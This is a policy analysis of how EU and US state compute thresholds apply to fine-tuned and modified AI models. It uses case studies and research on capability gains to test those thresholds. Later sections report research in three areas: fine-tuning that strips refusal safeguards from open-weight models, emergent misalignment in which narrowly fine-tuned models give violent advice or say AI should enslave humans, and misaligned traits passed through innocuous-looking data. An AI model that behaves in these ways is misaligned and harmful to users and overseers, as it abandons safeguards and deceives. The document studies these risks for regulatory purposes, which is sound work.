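INTELLECT-3 is large enough to count as a general-purpose model in the EU, but Prime Intellect probably trained it with less than a third of the original model's compute. The company would therefore be a provider only if its training had significantly changed the model in some other way.

The result could change if Prime Intellect could not estimate the original compute. The Commission's substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would then apply. The two fine-tuning stages used at least 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, more than half of that threshold, and reinforcement learning could easily have brought the total up to it. In practice, a rough estimate of the original compute would be enough to avoid the substitute. If Prime Intellect became a provider, it would need only the copyright policy and data summary required for open models, and it has already published a list of its datasets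 with their sizes.

#### Tülu 405B

Tülu 405B is a modified version of Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The EU's one-third test therefore compares the Allen Institute's training compute with a third of Llama's, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if all of the institute's training took 100 times as much compute as the one stage in the table, it would have used about 0.1% of Llama's compute. The institute therefore has no provider duties under the test, and Meta remains responsible for the original model. In California and New York, Llama 3.1 405B has 38% of the compute needed to count as a frontier model, and the institute's training adds too little to reach that threshold.

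### Open-weight models and the 10^26 threshold

An outside modifier can turn an existing model into a frontier model with a small amount of added compute only if the original is already above 10^26 operations or very close to it. Of the open-weight models with compute estimates here, Llama 3.1 405B comes closest, at 3.8 × 10^25. Kimi K2.5 is much further away. A model with its 32 billion active parameters would have to train on about 520 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Newer open models may be larger, but their developers do not have to publish how much compute they used.

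The most likely exception is xAI's Grok 3. xAI trained it on about 200,000 GPUs, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). If these were H100s running at 40% utilization, they would have reached 10^26 operations in about 15 days, and training runs of this size usually take longer.

It is less clear whether anyone outside xAI can modify Grok 3. When xAI released the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, Elon Musk promised to release Grok 3 in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. In February 2026 he confirmed the plan with a one-word post on X. A release in July 2026 instead provided the source code of Grok Build, a programming tool that runs on Grok 4.5, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026). There is no clear evidence that xAI has released Grok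 3's weights, so no open-weight model is confirmed to exceed 10^26 operations.

Without such a model, an outsider who downloads weights needs a very large training run to produce a frontier model. On the whole-model reading, that run would cost about $43 million at 2024 prices starting from Llama 3.1 405B, or up to $68 million starting from Kimi K2.5. On the own-compute reading, the modifier becomes a frontier developer only after spending about $70 million, whichever model it starts from. The two readings give almost the same result for Kimi K2.5 because its original training contributes so little to the total. They differ more for Llama, where a modifier that added between 6.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer only on the whole-model reading.

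Small amounts of added compute can already matter when customers fine-tune closed frontier models through the developer's interface, though it is uncertain whether the customer or the developer is legally the one training the model. If xAI released Grok 3's weights, anyone who downloaded and fine-tuned them would clearly be the one doing the training. Grok 2's license prohibits using the model to train other large AI models, and similar terms for Grok 3 might discourage some modifiers. Those terms would not change the legal definition, so on the whole-model reading, even a fine-tuning run costing a few hundred dollars would make someone a frontier developer.

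## Whether added compute tracks added capability or risk

Both ways of treating modified models rest on the assumption that a modification using little compute has little effect on capability or risk. Under the one-third test, a modifier who uses less compute than the threshold normally has no duties. Under the state laws, a small addition of compute changes a model's category only if the model was already close to 10^26 operations. But a modification that uses little compute could change a model's risk significantly even if it adds little capability.

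### Gains expressed as extra pre-training compute

Modifications are hard to compare when one improves a model's mathematics and another its programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put them on a common scale, which they call the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′ / C

Here C is the original model's training compute, and C′ is the training compute an unmodified model would need to match the modified model's score. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP does as well after fine-tuning as an unmodified model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the gain is 5.

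Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from the published results of earlier experiments. Most were above 5 and some above 20, although fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original compute. These are six of their cases, in order of added compute:

| Modification | Added training compute | Gain | Compute per answer afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | None | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
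| WebGPT: training to use a web browser | 0.01% | More than 13 on a question-answering test | Unchanged |
| Training a verifier to pick the best of 100 answers | 0.05% | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
| Toolformer: training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | 0.1% | More than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT: training to follow instructions | 0.3% | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | Unchanged |
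| Minerva: training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | 10% | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on mathematics tests | Unchanged |

Added training compute is a poor guide to capability gains in these cases. Minerva used about 1,000 times as large a share of the original compute as WebGPT, but its gain on science tests was smaller. Davidson and colleagues find that larger gains tend to take more compute, but sometimes that compute goes to running the model rather than training it, as with the verifier. None of the six modifications came close to using a third of the original compute.

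The estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and could often calculate only a lower bound. They call some of their figures implausibly high, and one estimate for Minerva on a mathematics test exceeds a million. Many of the gains are also narrow. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on some mathematics problems, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, but 20 times more pre-training would have improved many other abilities too.

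### Evidence from reasoning models

Reasoning training has broader effects. It uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem in writing before it answers. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pre-training compute would have matched a reasoning model's score, by fitting a curve to the pre-training compute and test scores of one company's models. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its reasoning model o1 was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pre-training compute. Across several tests and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times and centered on 10.

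Epoch AI thinks these reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. A modifier that achieved the same result with 20% of the original compute would stay below the one-third threshold. But only about half the gain came from the training, and the rest from letting the model write much longer answers. If the total gain is tenfold, an even split on a logarithmic scale means each contributed about a threefold gain.

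These figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI had to guess which models the companies had built from which others. Most of the tests also have answers that a program can easily check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. About 10% of the tests showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models were barely better at creative writing or guessing where someone took a photograph.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play chess to test how performance improves with added compute. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and learned from human games, then worked examples, then reinforcement learning on puzzles. Over the range tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score by roughly the same amount. If large language models behave the same way, going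 from 0.3% to 3% of the original compute would improve a model about as much as going from 3% to 30%. A modifier would then get much of the benefit long before using a third of the original compute.

The same amount of reinforcement learning also improved models more when they had longer pre-training, and a model's prediction error after pre-training predicted its later puzzle scores well. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small language model trained on mathematical text. These results support Heim and Koessler's emphasis on pre-training, but they also mean that adding the same percentage of compute can affect two models quite differently.

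The best division of compute between training stages seems to depend on the budget. For one small chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% of total compute as the budget grew. At 32%, reinforcement learning uses 47% as much compute as the stages before it, which is more than one third. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that pre-training should still receive the largest share. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less total training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on training a smaller model further after pre-training.

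Added compute, then, only partly tracks added capability. Small additions can produce large gains, though usually in a limited range of tasks. Heim and Koessler expect that later training will rarely let a model catch up with one that had orders of magnitude more pre-training, and Epoch AI's central estimate is consistent with this. Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute matched about 20 months of growth.

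### Small changes that make models less safe

Added compute tracks added risk much less closely than it tracks added capability, because a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that such safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

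Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in ways the modifier did not intend. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. According to a Nature Asia summary of the study (2026), the modified GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, such as violent advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. The original model gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and its mechanism remains unclear (Nature Asia, 2026).

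Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56% to 46%. Narrow fine-tuning of this kind needs very little compute. A dataset of 10 million tokens, for instance, would be less than a millionth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples.

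These results do not mean that every small fine-tune is harmful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models can have the same overall rate of misaligned answers but misbehave in entirely different ways. It proposes comparing each model on eight kinds of behavior with both its original and a model fine-tuned on harmless data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that misalignment can also pass from a teacher model to a student model through data that look harmless, such as lists of numbers.

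### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what someone with hostile intent could do by modifying it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. The modified model almost never refused unsafe requests but kept its general abilities.

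The gains in capability were more limited. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer, but it still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. The two scored about the same on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. Cybersecurity training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model had not reached "High" capability in either field. "High" is the level at which, for example, a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

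OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that better software tools might have raised the scores, and that more pre-training might have given the model more dangerous knowledge. They did not fine-tune the competing open models in the same way, so the comparison understates what those models could do. They warn that a series of open releases, each adding only a little, could gradually reach dangerous levels.

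The experiment is also weak evidence about low-compute changes in capability. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they do not report how much compute their own training used. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $1 million buys about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than a third of the compute used to train any original model below 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

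The results suggest that the danger of removing safeguards depends mainly on what the original model can already do. A model's total compute gives some indication of that, even when the modification adds almost none, so it makes sense for the state laws and the EU to carry over the original model's compute. The ratio of added to original compute doesn't, because removing the safeguards might take the same tiny fraction for a weak model as for a very powerful one.

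### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter, which should lead to light duties such as notification and testing. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer may be able to lower a model's score on one test without making it much less capable, but using less compute usually reduces capability.

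Only some of these advantages apply to modifications. A modifier can estimate its own compute early and with little effort, but this compute predicts the result less well than pre-training compute does. Heim and Koessler, who make the leading case for compute thresholds, would set the threshold for original models with later improvements in mind, possibly with a safety margin of about a factor of ten, rather than use compute to judge modifications. They would also periodically repeat capability tests on improved versions.

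When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, testing can later show that a harmless model above it needs no further precautions, but nobody has to test a dangerous modification below it. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models may be dangerous and expect other laws to deal with part of that risk. The Commission can still look for a significant change below the one-third threshold, but it would first have to find out about the modification, which the modifier normally has no duty to report.

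### Improvements that no training count records

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects, in a 2024 paper quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, that many techniques greatly improve a model's performance without adding to its training compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that a threshold encourages companies to keep their models below it without necessarily making them less dangerous. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether a threshold should depend on computations and cost or on a system's actual risks.

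Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the threshold's limited role as a filter. They also expect the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, published a much faster estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. If progress were 60× per year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later. The estimate depends on how the author subjectively weights different capability levels, but even a tenfold yearly improvement would quickly make a fixed threshold outdated.

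Extra computation when a model is used is the clearest example of what a training count leaves out. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of compute per answer can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^26, but the total counted toward a legal threshold would not change.

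This improvement costs money every time someone uses the model. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that costs about $0.00014, and 1,000 times the compute costs about $0.14. Real costs are higher, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training. An attacker with a few important questions could easily afford this, but a company answering a billion questions a month would pay about $140 million a month instead of $140,000.

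Running a model many times on the same problem also does not help with every task. Wallace and colleagues found that taking gpt-oss's most common answer from many attempts did not improve its biology scores. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level cybersecurity challenges. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on their own computers, but the attempts would be hard to hide on someone else's live system.

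Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take the computation used to generate answers into account when they apply compute thresholds. That would be difficult because users choose how much computation to use for each answer after the developer has released the model, so the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

### Four alternatives applied to one modified model

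Suppose a company applies reinforcement learning to the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It adds 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5%, at a cost of about $315,000. The new version is much better at mathematics and biology and refuses fewer dangerous requests. Its total of 9.45 × 10^24 FLOP is below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the states' 10^26, and the company is far below the one-third threshold. Other triggers would give different results:

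| Trigger | Who could apply it | When | Would it cover this model? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum for modifications | The modifier, from its own records | Before training | Depends on the level | Cheap but harmful changes |
| Threshold by developer | A regulator, from company accounts | Before training | Only if the company is large | Modifications by small companies and individuals |
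| Effective compute | A developer with several comparable models | After training | Uncertain | Worse conduct without better scores |
| Capability tests | The modifier, the original developer or an outside evaluator | During or after training | Yes, if the tests include biology | Abilities and behavior that nobody tests |

A fixed minimum is the easiest trigger to apply but hard to set. The company used 150 times the 3 × 10^21 FLOP minimum in the AI Office's draft rule for ordinary models, but only about 1.5% of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP minimum in SB 1047. The studies of emergent misalignment suggest that a minimum low enough to cover every harmful change would also cover a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning.

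A threshold by developer would apply to the whole company, based for example on its yearly spending on AI development. It would cover everything a large developer made, including distilled models and modified versions, so regulators would not have to decide which operations belong to which model. The revenue test in the state laws differs because it applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. A spending threshold of $100 million would not cover a start-up that made this modification for $315,000, although its model would be just as dangerous as an identical one from a large company.

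Effective compute combines the amount of compute with improvements in method. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes Epoch researchers, who define it as the increase in scale that would match a model's performance without innovation. Some AI companies have used the idea in their safety policies to decide when a model has changed enough to need new risk tests. If the company's training produced the tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimates for reasoning models, its model would have an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI's full range is 1 to 100 times, so the figure could be anywhere from 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold, to 9 × 10^26, which is well above the states'.

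The result would also depend on the choice of tests, since a model can improve tenfold in mathematics and not at all in creative writing. Few modifiers could calculate it, because that requires scores from several similar models trained with different amounts of compute. Even Epoch AI had too few data points to fit a curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than training compute but much harder to measure.

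Capability tests are the most direct measure of the abilities that matter. A biology test should detect this model's improvement, and a separate test of how often it refuses dangerous requests should detect its weaker safeguards. But good tests are expensive to develop. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, PhD scientists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used that were not available online. A small modifier could not easily produce such a test, and publishing it would let developers train their models on the answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that ordinary tests, which examine only a model's answers, give a lower bound on the worst it could do.

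The original developer could avoid part of this problem by testing likely modifications before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did. This would cover small modifications that nobody reports. Such testing is still rare, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported fine-tuning tests of this kind before release. The method is also immature, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behavior rigorously. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for this uncertainty with a safety buffer, so that developers take precautions at capability levels below those they consider dangerous.
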